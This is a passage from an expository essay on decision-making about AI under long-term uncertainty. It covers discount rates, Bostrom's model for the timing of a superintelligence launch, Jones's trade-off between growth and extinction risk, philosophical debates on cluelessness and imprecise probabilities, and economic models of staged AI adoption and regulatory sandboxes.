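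| Assumption | Research is better if r is below | Equivalent to one event every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth, with about as much welfare each year as now | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| Humanity spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, but with 100 times the welfare, and the research is 5,000 times as effective | 0.006 | 170 years |

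Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is toward the high end of plausible values for r, so the research is probably the better choice if humanity spreads to other stars. If humanity stays on Earth, public health is the better choice unless the other assumptions are more favorable to the research.

Uncertainty about r favors the research because the lowest possible rates dominate the average, which is also why Weitzman's rate falls. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle other stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million. These chances alone make the research about 47 times as valuable as public health. If there is also a one in a million chance that settled stars will each support an astronomical number of simulated minds, the research becomes more than a hundred billion times as valuable, as Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reports.

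These results depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and Tarsney is not sure that anyone should act on them. The probabilities are also unknown. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of such vast simulated populations might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, an estimate Tarsney considers overconfident.

The model is more useful for ordinary decisions, because it makes people consider how long an act's effects will last. If a competitor would have released much the same AI system two years later, most of the benefits of releasing it first will soon disappear. But if the release leads to lock-in, its effects will last, and r is close to zero.

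### Why a lower weight does not settle an unknown sign

Unpredictability alone doesn't justify discounting the distant future, because an effect can be unpredictable without getting smaller over time. Suppose an act will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm in fifty years, and nobody can say which. Discounting at 3% a year reduces the stakes to about 23 units either way, but the decision-maker is still clueless about whether the act will do good or harm.

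Discounting can settle the choice if it gives later consequences so little weight that near-term effects outweigh anything that might come later. In the regulator's table, Release is 4 units better than Stage in the near term but 160 worse in fifty years if the system is harmful. Release is better in every state only if later payoffs are weighted at less than 4/160, or 2.5%. This requires a discount rate of at least 7.4%.

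A much lower rate is enough to change the expected values. With the advisers' more pessimistic probabilities, the later payoffs average 33 for Release and 39.5 for Stage. Discounting them over fifty years gives these totals:

| Discount rate | Weight at 50 years | Release | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.78 | 35.7 | 36.8 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 17.4 | 14.8 |
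| 7% | 0.03 | 11.0 | 7.2 |

Release overtakes Stage at a discount rate of about 1%. With the advisers' first, more hopeful probabilities, Release is ahead at every discount rate. So a regulator who discounts at 3% no longer needs to know whether the chance of lasting harm is 10% or 15%. But the regulator now has to decide whether to discount at 0.5% or 3%, which is partly an ethical question that the advisers cannot answer by studying the technology.

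A single discount rate can also mislead the regulator when good and bad effects fade at different speeds. Suppose other developers would gradually have supplied the same benefits, so the payoffs in the benign, mixed and rival states fade at 2% a year, while lasting harm does not fade at all. Even with the more hopeful probabilities, Stage is worth 20 and Release 15. If the regulator had applied 2% to everything, Release would have appeared better, at 27.7 against 22.6 for Stage. If people could repair the harm while the benefits lasted, the error would go the other way. The regulator therefore needs to consider how long each consequence would last, even if it cannot predict which will occur.

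### When to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies discounting to one of the largest decisions anyone might face. It takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom does not claim that this view is right overall, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

Since everyone alive today is going to die anyway, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect another 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

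(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%.

People could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40), m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and s the rate at which safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. These effects balance, and it is time to launch, when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

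P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, P* is 19%. The best delay is then 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%. If the risk starts at 5%, there should be no delay.

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by half each year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that launching immediately is best, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. The best delay depends on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody knows how to forecast.

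Now suppose people give later years of their lives less weight, at a rate δ. The formula becomes

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ + s)

A higher discount rate δ lowers the acceptable risk and postpones the launch. The main benefit of a successful launch is extra centuries of life, most of them far away, so discounting shrinks it much more than it shrinks the loss of the next few decades in a catastrophe. If safety never improves, a discount rate of 3% reduces the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

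The effect can be reversed if life after a successful launch is also better. If each year is then k times as good as a year now, the threshold is

P* = (m₀ + δ − (m₁ + δ)/k) / (m₀ + δ + s)

The next table shows the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Discount rate | Later life equally good (k = 1) | Later life twice as good (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
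| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

When life would be much better after the launch, every year of waiting is a year of worse life, and impatient people mind this more. Under the formula, discounting hastens the launch when k is greater than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s. If the risk falls by 10% a year, later life needs to be only 1.23 times as good. If it falls by 1% a year, later life must be 3.4 times as good, because the delays are longer and the gains in safety come later.

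Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year of life less the more years they already have. If the discount rate is 3% and later life is twice as good, this lengthens the delay in the table's example from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The launch would still go ahead with about a one in five chance of killing everyone.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and slows again after they solve the easiest problems. It is then often best to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but stresses that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

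### Objections to the timing model

Most of the criticism concerns the person-affecting premise. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. For example, they want their children to be happy, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting, but that people also have parents, who have less time left. He agreed that the analysis leaves out people's desire for the world not to end.

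Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the premise decides the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, he said, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that working out what different moral views imply is worthwhile, and that governments act more as if they cared only about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments favor the living, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

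Habryka's point is the stronger one, because even a modest concern for future generations changes the result. Another commenter reran the basic model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of catastrophe at launch falls from 19% to about 6%.

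Another objection draws on a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of people killed. The simple model would then imply that it is acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the 97% threshold shows only when average life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. His reply is fair, but it means the threshold can support launching only when combined with a view about who bears the risk and who benefits.

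Some readers asked why the paper doesn't estimate the chance that ordinary medicine will greatly extend life. Bostrom agreed that such progress would favor a longer wait. If people could expect to live another 200 years without superintelligence, the 9.4-year delay in the basic example would become 24 years.

One reader feared that every new generation would rerun the model and postpone the launch again. This would not happen in the basic model, because the decision depends only on the current risk, which keeps falling. But Bostrom describes a similar danger in practice. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always have personal reasons to wait.

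### Trading growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should use a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the wealth gained so far.

Another year of AI raises consumption by a proportion g but has a probability h of killing everyone. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth g/h times a year's consumption, which here is ten times. Jones starts with a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the ratio eventually reaches ten. How soon depends on η, which also appears in the Ramsey rule.

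| η | Years of using AI | Consumption grows to | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times its starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists regard all three values of η as reasonable, and the acceptable risk differs by a factor of more than ten. If η is 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify a one-off extinction risk above 14%, because there is a ceiling on how much better off wealth can make people. (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman go further and find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly.)

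Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes them live longer. They are then accepting one risk of death to reduce another, so it matters less how quickly they tire of extra consumption. This is why Bostrom's thresholds are so much higher than most of Jones's. In Jones's example the yearly risk never falls, so starting later gains nothing, while in Bostrom's model a delay makes the launch safer.

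In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much society should spend on making AI less dangerous. The answer was often at least 1% of national income each year, even for people who give no weight to future generations.

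## Can outcomes past the horizon be given probabilities?

Bostrom's and Jones's models both require a probability that AI kills everyone. If people can reasonably assign probabilities to outcomes so far outside any forecasting record, a regulator can compare expected values in the ordinary way, and robust policies and precautionary rules are at most shortcuts. Without such probabilities, the regulator can't weight the payoffs and needs another rule. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem using examples from charity, where the donor wants to do as much good as possible and most of the good or harm may come later.

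### Effects that plausibly cancel out

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea which of our acts have the better consequences, because most of those consequences lie in a future we can't foresee. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives the example of Johann Kühberger, director of music at Passau cathedral, who told his successor that he had once saved Adolf Hitler, then a boy, from drowning in the Danube.

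Trivial acts raise the same problem, as Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016). Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows partly from the help. These effects persist because they reach more people in each generation. They are also unlikely to cancel exactly. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will differ from zero by about 80 on average.

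Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on. But the decision depends on expected values. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. These possibilities cancel out, so the foreseeable benefit to the old lady gives helping the higher expected value. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and does not consider it a real problem.

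Lenman rejects the principle behind this answer, that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. This *principle of indifference* contradicts itself if it is applied everywhere. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about its color. Dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, while a list of ten colors gives it 1/10. Greaves replies that the contradiction discredits only the unrestricted principle. Medical statisticians often start from a similar assumption, and anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing their results. The reply is convincing in the old lady's case, because the two stories are exact mirror images.

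### Reasons on both sides

*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to expect one act to have systematically better long-term effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves uses the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets save many children's lives. This may increase the population, but it may also reduce it, because parents who expect their children to live have fewer. Mogensen cites studies that support each possibility. It's also unclear which result would be better, since a larger population strains nature more but produces more inventions.

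The arguments that the world has too many people rest on different evidence from the arguments that it has too few, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. The choice between Release and Stage is similar. Staging might expose a harm while there are still few users, or it might leave the market to an unsafe rival, and these possibilities depend on quite different mechanisms.

### Using a range of probabilities

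The orthodox answer is to settle on a best estimate anyway and maximise expected value. Greaves thinks this may be right. Mogensen calls it naive because the estimate is more precise than the evidence supports. The main alternative is to use *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments instead of one.

Under the rule called *maximality*, an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value under every assignment in the set. Suppose the regulator's set contains both of the advisers' assignments:

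| | Expected value if the chance of harm is 10% | Expected value if it is 15% | Verdict under maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 58 | 43 | Permissible |
| Stage | 51 | 45.5 | Permissible |
| Hold | −10 | −10 | Impermissible |

Release and Stage both beat Hold under both probability assignments, so Hold is impermissible. It would still be impermissible with a much wider set of assignments. If any extra probability of harm is taken from the benign state, Hold becomes permissible only when the set includes an assignment that puts the chance of lasting harm above about 65%.

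Under maximality, Release and Stage are unranked, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, adding one unit of value to either would make that option better. But adding 1 to Stage in every state gives it 52 and 46.5, and both options remain permissible. The same is true if Release gets the extra unit. The regulator therefore has to choose on other grounds, such as a legal duty or the size of the possible regret.

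The rule can permit an option that is never the best. Suppose a compromise plan is worth 54 under the first assignment and 44 under the second. Release beats it only under the first and Stage only under the second, so the rule permits it. But tossing a coin between Release and Stage would be better under both assignments, at 54.5 and 44.25.

Mogensen considers two other rules. One permits only acts that are best under at least one probability assignment. This excludes the compromise, but it also rules out consistently preferring bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, which many people do and which may be reasonable. The other rule picks the act whose lowest expected value is highest, which here is Stage (45.5 against 43). It requires everyone to act as though the most pessimistic estimate were true. Mogensen claims only that no rival to maximality is clearly better.

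### What this does to long-term priorities

Make-A-Wish, an American charity, spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a critically ill child's wish. In 2018 GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with their time and money, consider this an easy comparison.

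Mogensen argues that maximality permits donating to either bed nets or Make-A-Wish, because long-term effects matter so much more than immediate ones. By one of Bostrom's estimates, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, saving one life is worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁶. Bed nets affect population, economic growth and technology, and nobody can show that they don't raise the risk of extinction by more than that. At least one reasonable assignment of probabilities will therefore favor Make-A-Wish.

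Projects aimed directly at the far future, such as warning people about dangerous AI, face the same difficulty. Mogensen points out that we have no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims and little prospect of getting any. A concern for the best consequences may therefore not require such work, though it doesn't follow that people should stop doing it. Mogensen is inclined to believe that effective altruists have the right priorities, but does not know how to defend those priorities without understating the uncertainty. The argument also depends on the set of probability assignments being wide enough to include conflicting ones, and Mogensen admits that this claim rests largely on intuition.

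### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that even a set of probabilities doesn't fully account for futures that people have thought of only in outline or not at all. Because people can't say how to weigh these futures against each other, any precise value for a policy's total effects would be arbitrary. DiGiovanni concludes that for an impartial altruist, who counts everyone's welfare equally however far away they are, the range of values is so wide that no strategy comes out better than another.

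This doesn't apply to everyday decisions. We understand well enough what happens when someone eats a sandwich, and we have a long record of people eating them safely. We have no such understanding or record for attempts to improve the whole future, and people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what would help. For instance, early warnings about advanced AI may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now building it. DiGiovanni argues that keeping options open doesn't avoid the problem, because it helps only if the people who later use those options do more good than harm.

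The argument is strongest for someone who wants to improve the universe as a whole. The regulator's question, how a technology will affect one country over fifty years, is narrower and has more precedents, so the range should be narrower too. But it is hard to say when an understanding is too coarse to support a best guess. Critics raised this problem in August 2026 during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online event about DiGiovanni's argument. The judges of the accompanying essay competition, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, awarded several prizes but withheld the largest because no entry had substantially changed their minds.

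### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

DiGiovanni has also helped to develop a way of choosing despite all this, called *bracketing*. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) suggests ignoring the people for whom one is clueless about which act is better, and deciding by the effects on everyone else. For example, a donor may know that bed nets would do more for the children they protect than Make-A-Wish would do for one sick child. If the donor is clueless about the effects on everyone else, bracketing ignores those effects and favors the nets. In general, it favors near-term causes.

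Under one version, we consider each person separately. Suppose an act certainly gives Ann 1. It also gives Ben either 20 or −20, nobody knows which, and gives Cara the opposite of Ben's amount, minus 5. Under this version, we should ignore Ben and Cara and choose the act because Ann gains. But Ben and Cara together lose 5 either way, so the act lowers the total by 4. A second version avoids this mistake by considering the largest groups whose total is clear, which here means all three people.

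Both versions can rank acts in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may leave out different people. Kollin and colleagues show that an agent who applies bracketing to whole plans can still avoid a series of exchanges that is sure to lose value. The second version also does not rank the acts when the largest clear groups disagree about which is better.

In the regulator's case, suppose the two groups are people today and people in fifty years. For the later group, Release is better under the first assignment (48 to 45) and Stage is better under the second (39.5 to 33). A regulator who uses bracketing leaves that group out and chooses Release, because its near-term gain is 10 and Stage's is 6. The regulator would still choose Release if its near-term gain were only 6.01. This is hard to accept, because a certain advantage of 0.01 then determines the choice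 while a possible loss of 200 is ignored. Bracketing is more attractive for a donor choosing between charities than for a regulator deciding whether to risk lasting harm.

### The case for a single number

Supporters of precise probabilities argue that the regulator can't avoid choosing, because refusing to decide amounts to choosing Hold. Someone who compares expected values and prefers Release to Stage is treating the chance of lasting harm as less than about 13.7%, so they might as well state the figure and let others challenge it. Critics reply that having to choose is not a reason to choose Release. That is true, but the regulator still needs some way to decide.

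*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2021) argues that people usually have at least a weak reason to favor some probability estimates over others. They may not know the exact chance of rain tomorrow, but they find some figures more plausible than others. Maximality ignores these differences, because it ranks one option above another only if that option does better under every probability assignment in the range. A precise estimate uses all the information, and it is better than a coin toss if it tends even slightly toward the truth. Defenders of ranges answer that nobody knows how much weight to give these impressions, so choosing the weights raises the same problem as choosing the probabilities.

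Maximality can also permit a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another series. Mogensen discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose the chance of some event could be anything from 30% to 70%. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. A second bet, offered next, pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But the first bet has an expected value of −$2.50 if the chance is 70%, and so does the second if the chance is 30%. Maximality therefore permits refusing both bets, and so the sure $5. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one, because the first is favorable below 60% and the second above 40%.

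The regulator could make a similar mistake by switching from Release to Stage and then paying 1 to switch back. Maximality permits each step, but the regulator ends up with Release minus 1. Defenders of maximality can apply the rule to whole plans, which rules out refusing both bets because that is worse than accepting both under every assignment. The regulator must then let past choices limit later ones, even when those past choices don't affect what the remaining options would achieve. This is a real drawback, though a regulator that keeps records can probably tolerate it.

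Lewis also objects that a range of probabilities may never narrow, even with new evidence. Someone might consider every starting opinion about a coin reasonable, including one held as firmly as if 10,000 earlier flips had all landed tails. If 90 of the next 100 flips land heads, a person starting from that opinion would still put the chance of heads at about 1%. Excluding such extreme opinions would require choosing a cutoff, but the reason for using a range was to avoid arbitrary choices.

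The practical evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 Lewis, after almost no research, gave a 10% chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro area by the end of 2018. No country did. Someone who gave a range of probabilities extending above 50%, instead of a single number, could not have said whether an even-money bet against a referendum was better than no bet. Lewis reports that quick estimates like this usually beat chance, even when the forecaster knows little about the subject. DiGiovanni replies that elections and referendums are familiar and give quick feedback, unlike the effects of a policy on the whole future. The forecasts show that rough guesses can be informative, but not how far ahead this remains true.

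### Cluelessness as an estimate that could easily change

Lewis agrees that complex cluelessness is troubling, but explains it without imprecise probabilities. On this view, people are clueless in the complex sense when further thought would easily change their estimate. A thousand years of study would not reveal how to move one's hand so as to prevent hurricanes, so there is no point in trying to find out. It is also very hard to say whether economic growth is good in the long run, but a week's work on the question would probably change one's estimate. For Lewis, discomfort about such a question is a sign that one should investigate further, if there is time.

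With a precise estimate, the regulator can also calculate how much a study would be worth. If the two advisers' assignments are equally likely to be right, Release has an expected value of 50.5. If a study revealed which was right, the regulator would choose Release in one case and Stage in the other, for an average of (58 + 45.5)/2 = 51.75. The study is therefore worth up to 1.25 units.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill defend expected value against the problem of unawareness in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help distant generations and might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without considering the benefits of science. They reply that thinking of a new possibility, like learning any other fact, may change which act is best, but that doesn't make it irrational to act on one's present estimate. Everything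 nobody has thought of can go into a catch-all state with its own probability and value.

Choosing that value is difficult, as it was with Dominitz and Manski's residual state. Greaves and MacAskill show how to include unknown outcomes in the calculation, but the regulator still has to judge how Release and Stage would compare under those outcomes.

### Whether to take a job in AI safety

Suppose someone has an offer to join the safety team at an AI company. Their work might make dangerous systems easier to control. It might also lead managers to take greater risks, or make the company's products more useful, which would bring in money for more powerful models. Their commute would change which children other people conceive, but that is a case of simple cluelessness, so they can ignore it.

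To keep the numbers simple, suppose the job would either lower or raise the chance of catastrophe by the same small amount, and that everything else about it is equal to their present job. The views then give different advice:

- With a single estimate of 52% that the job would lower the risk, they should take it. But Lewis's account suggests talking to people in the field first, because a few conversations might change the estimate to 45%.
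- With a range from 40% to 60%, maximality permits either choice, so they can decide by which work they would enjoy more.
- On DiGiovanni's view, the range also has to allow for effects that nobody has imagined, so further research may not narrow it enough. An impartial concern for the future gives no answer, but other values, such as honesty or loyalty, still can.
- Under bracketing, they would leave out the people whose prospects depend on the risk of catastrophe and consider those they can be more confident about helping, perhaps by donating part of their salary.

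Maximality can still rule out some versions of the job. Suppose the company would let them choose not to publish any results that could help others build more powerful models, and this would be safer on every reasonable estimate. Maximality then forbids taking the job without that condition, even if they can't say whether taking it at all is better than refusing.

Greaves points out that ordinary decisions, such as which job to accept or whether to have children, also have strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make these decisions without being paralysed, which suggests that cluelessness about AI shouldn't paralyse anyone either. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people usually find out whether a job suits them, while a safety researcher may never learn whether their work sped up dangerous development.

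### Evidence that could narrow the dispute

No experiment can show whether rational people must assign precise probabilities. But both sides also make claims about how well people judge distant effects, and researchers could test some of those claims.

The economist Philip Trammell, whose work Lewis discusses, proposes a model in which people must think about a question for some time before their guesses beat chance. This might take a fraction of a second for some questions and thousands of years for others. Researchers could test this with pairs of old policies whose effects over 25 years are now fairly well known, asking people who don't know the results which policy did better. They could score the answers after a minute, a day and a month of study. If quick guesses beat chance even when the effects depended on politics and technology, that would support Lewis. If a month of study made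 no difference, wide ranges would look more reasonable.

Knowing how often new considerations reverse a judgement would also help. Researchers could compare forecasting methods in fields where such reversals are common and fields where they are rare. A method that worked well in both would deserve more trust on questions about AI.

The most useful evidence for the job-seeker would be about earlier safety research: which results companies used to build more capable systems, which ones delayed a risky release, and whether someone else would have done the same work anyway. This evidence would not reveal every long-term effect, but it might move the range from 40–60% to 52–65%. Taking the job would then be the right choice under maximality, as it would be with a single estimate.

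## Does waiting teach more than using the technology?

In the two-period example, waiting was better than releasing at once only because researchers would discover whether the technology was harmful even if nobody used it. Economists who study how fast to adopt AI give different advice largely because they disagree about where such knowledge comes from.

### When time alone gives the warning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back.

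In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the risk of a disaster as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year, so each year without one makes it a little less likely that there will ever be one. They defend the assumption that this rate doesn't depend on adoption by saying that people can often recognize a technology's potential misuses before its use is widespread.

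Suppose the new technology suits every sector equally well, as in their numerical example. A sector should then adopt it when

N − O > p × λ × η × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are what the sector would produce with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is the immediate yearly gain from switching. On the right, p is the current probability that a disaster is coming, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and ρ is the discount rate. The bracket is what the sector loses if it is stuck, which is the old technology's output forever plus yearly damage of d times the new technology's output.

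In the example, p starts at 20%, twice the median risk of an existential catastrophe in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Their formula gives the following path as long as no disaster occurs:

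| Years | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Faster growth brings the first sectors in sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. It then slows everyone else down. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume damage is proportional to capability, so a technology that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster. (An AI system that writes better prose can write better disinformation.)

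The other reason is that growth makes the distant future count for more. At a discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at 2.6% forever has a present value of 71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is 500. Growth also raises the present value of a safe technology's benefits, but a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them, while adopting too early could make the loss permanent.

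This result is fragile because 3.8% is close to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 6% and everything else stays the same, the formula gives full adoption after about 31 years with slower growth and 24 years with faster growth. The surprising conclusion then disappears, although adoption is still gradual.

The published article treats this more carefully than Acemoglu and Lensman's working paper of July 2023, which uses the same numbers. The main text of the working paper covers only damage at least as large as the new technology's output. The published version brings in a result from the appendix that when the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Its abstract now limits the paradox to cases where damage is large. The published version also corrects a condition that the working paper had reversed. The corrected condition is that adoption speeds up when the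 new technology's growth advantage is below a threshold that rises over time. The published version adds that any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman also try a version in which damage does not grow with capability. Adoption is then much faster, and faster growth speeds it up. They think their original assumption, that damage does grow with capability, better fits many of the dangers people fear from AI, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation.

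### When only use reveals the harm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that AI's risks were real and that companies could address them properly only if they "ship product and learn". His company makes money by shipping products, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works out what follows if Altman is right.

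Gans calls the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model *lab learning*, because it needs no real users. With the alternative, learning by doing, harm becomes apparent only when people use the technology, and wider use makes this more likely. If we learn nothing by waiting, the quasi-option value of waiting is zero.

The two-period example can show the difference. The technology yields 10 per period, with a 25% chance that it also does damage of 30, and the second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. Suppose the regulator releases it to a fraction x of the population. If it is harmful, the chance that anyone notices by the second period is also x. The first period is worth 2.5x on average, and the second depends on what has happened:

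- The technology is safe (75%). Everyone uses it, for a payoff of 10.
- It is harmful and nobody has noticed (25% × (1 − x)). Everyone uses it, for a payoff of −20.
- It is harmful and people have noticed (25% × x). If the regulator can withdraw it, the payoff is 0. If not, the first users are stuck with it, for a payoff of −20x.

When the regulator can withdraw the technology, the total is

2.5x + 0.9 × [7.5 − 5(1 − x)] = 2.25 + 7x

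which is highest when x is 1. The regulator should release it to everyone at once, for an expected payoff of 9.25. When the regulator cannot withdraw it, the stuck users cost another 0.9 × 0.25 × x × 20x, and the total becomes

2.25 + 7x − 4.5x²

This is highest when x is 7/9. The regulator should release the technology to about 78% of people, for an expected payoff of 4.97.

| | Time alone reveals harm | Only use reveals harm |
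|---|---|---|
| The regulator can withdraw it | Release to everyone: 9.25 | Release to everyone: 9.25 |
| The regulator cannot withdraw it | Wait: 6.75 | Release to 78%: 4.97 |

If release is reversible, the source of the knowledge makes no difference here, because the regulator can release the technology and still act on any warning. But the source matters a great deal when release is irreversible. A regulator who waited in the bottom right-hand case would get 2.25, less than half of what it could have had.

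Learning by doing brings the decisions of optimists and pessimists closer together. With no chance to learn, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 25% would release the technology to everyone, and one who puts it at 35% would refuse. If regulators can learn from the technology's use, the first would withhold it from 22% of people so that fewer are stuck with it if the news is bad. The second should release it to 46%, which is worth 0.89 on average, even though releasing it to everyone would lose 0.95. An irreversible trial of this kind stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm reaches about 37%.

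If release is reversible, the limit is about 49%. The formula in the 2024 conference version of Gans's paper has a sign error that would put the limit at 90%, so the figures here are calculated directly from the payoffs. In the abstract of the published 2025 article, Gans keeps the main conclusion that learning by doing generally favors faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, says a pause is justified only if people can learn about the harms while it lasts. Otherwise, it says, there is no alternative to pushing forward "unless you are really worried". This large exception also appears in Gans's model, where a regulator who thinks the chance of harm is well above a third should hold back an irreversible technology even if the delay teaches nothing.

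One country can also learn from another's use of a technology, which Gans's model leaves out because it has a single decision-maker. A government that waits while its neighbors adopt the technology will see many of the harms without suffering them. If every government reasons this way, too few will go first.

### Learning from a few users

Gans assumes that to have a 78% chance of discovering a harm, the regulator has to expose 78% of the population to it. That assumption describes most product testing poorly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that the regulator learns more from the first users than from later ones, so a trial with a small group can reveal most of what a full release would.

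If a trial with 5% of the population were certain to expose any harm, and those users could never stop using the technology, the trial would be worth 6.65, almost as much as learning the truth without any users. A trial that might miss the harm is still better than Gans's 78% release if it has at least a 61% chance of finding the harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and bear only part of the harm. Developers therefore skip trials that a regulator would want, and when they do run trials, they choose larger ones than a regulator would. Making them pay for any damage does not solve this, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. A tax could correct for the optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would claim to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

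Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a simpler rule. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or require a trial. After a trial, it decides whether to allow wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. More than 50 financial regulators have run schemes like this, known as *regulatory sandboxes*, since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015.

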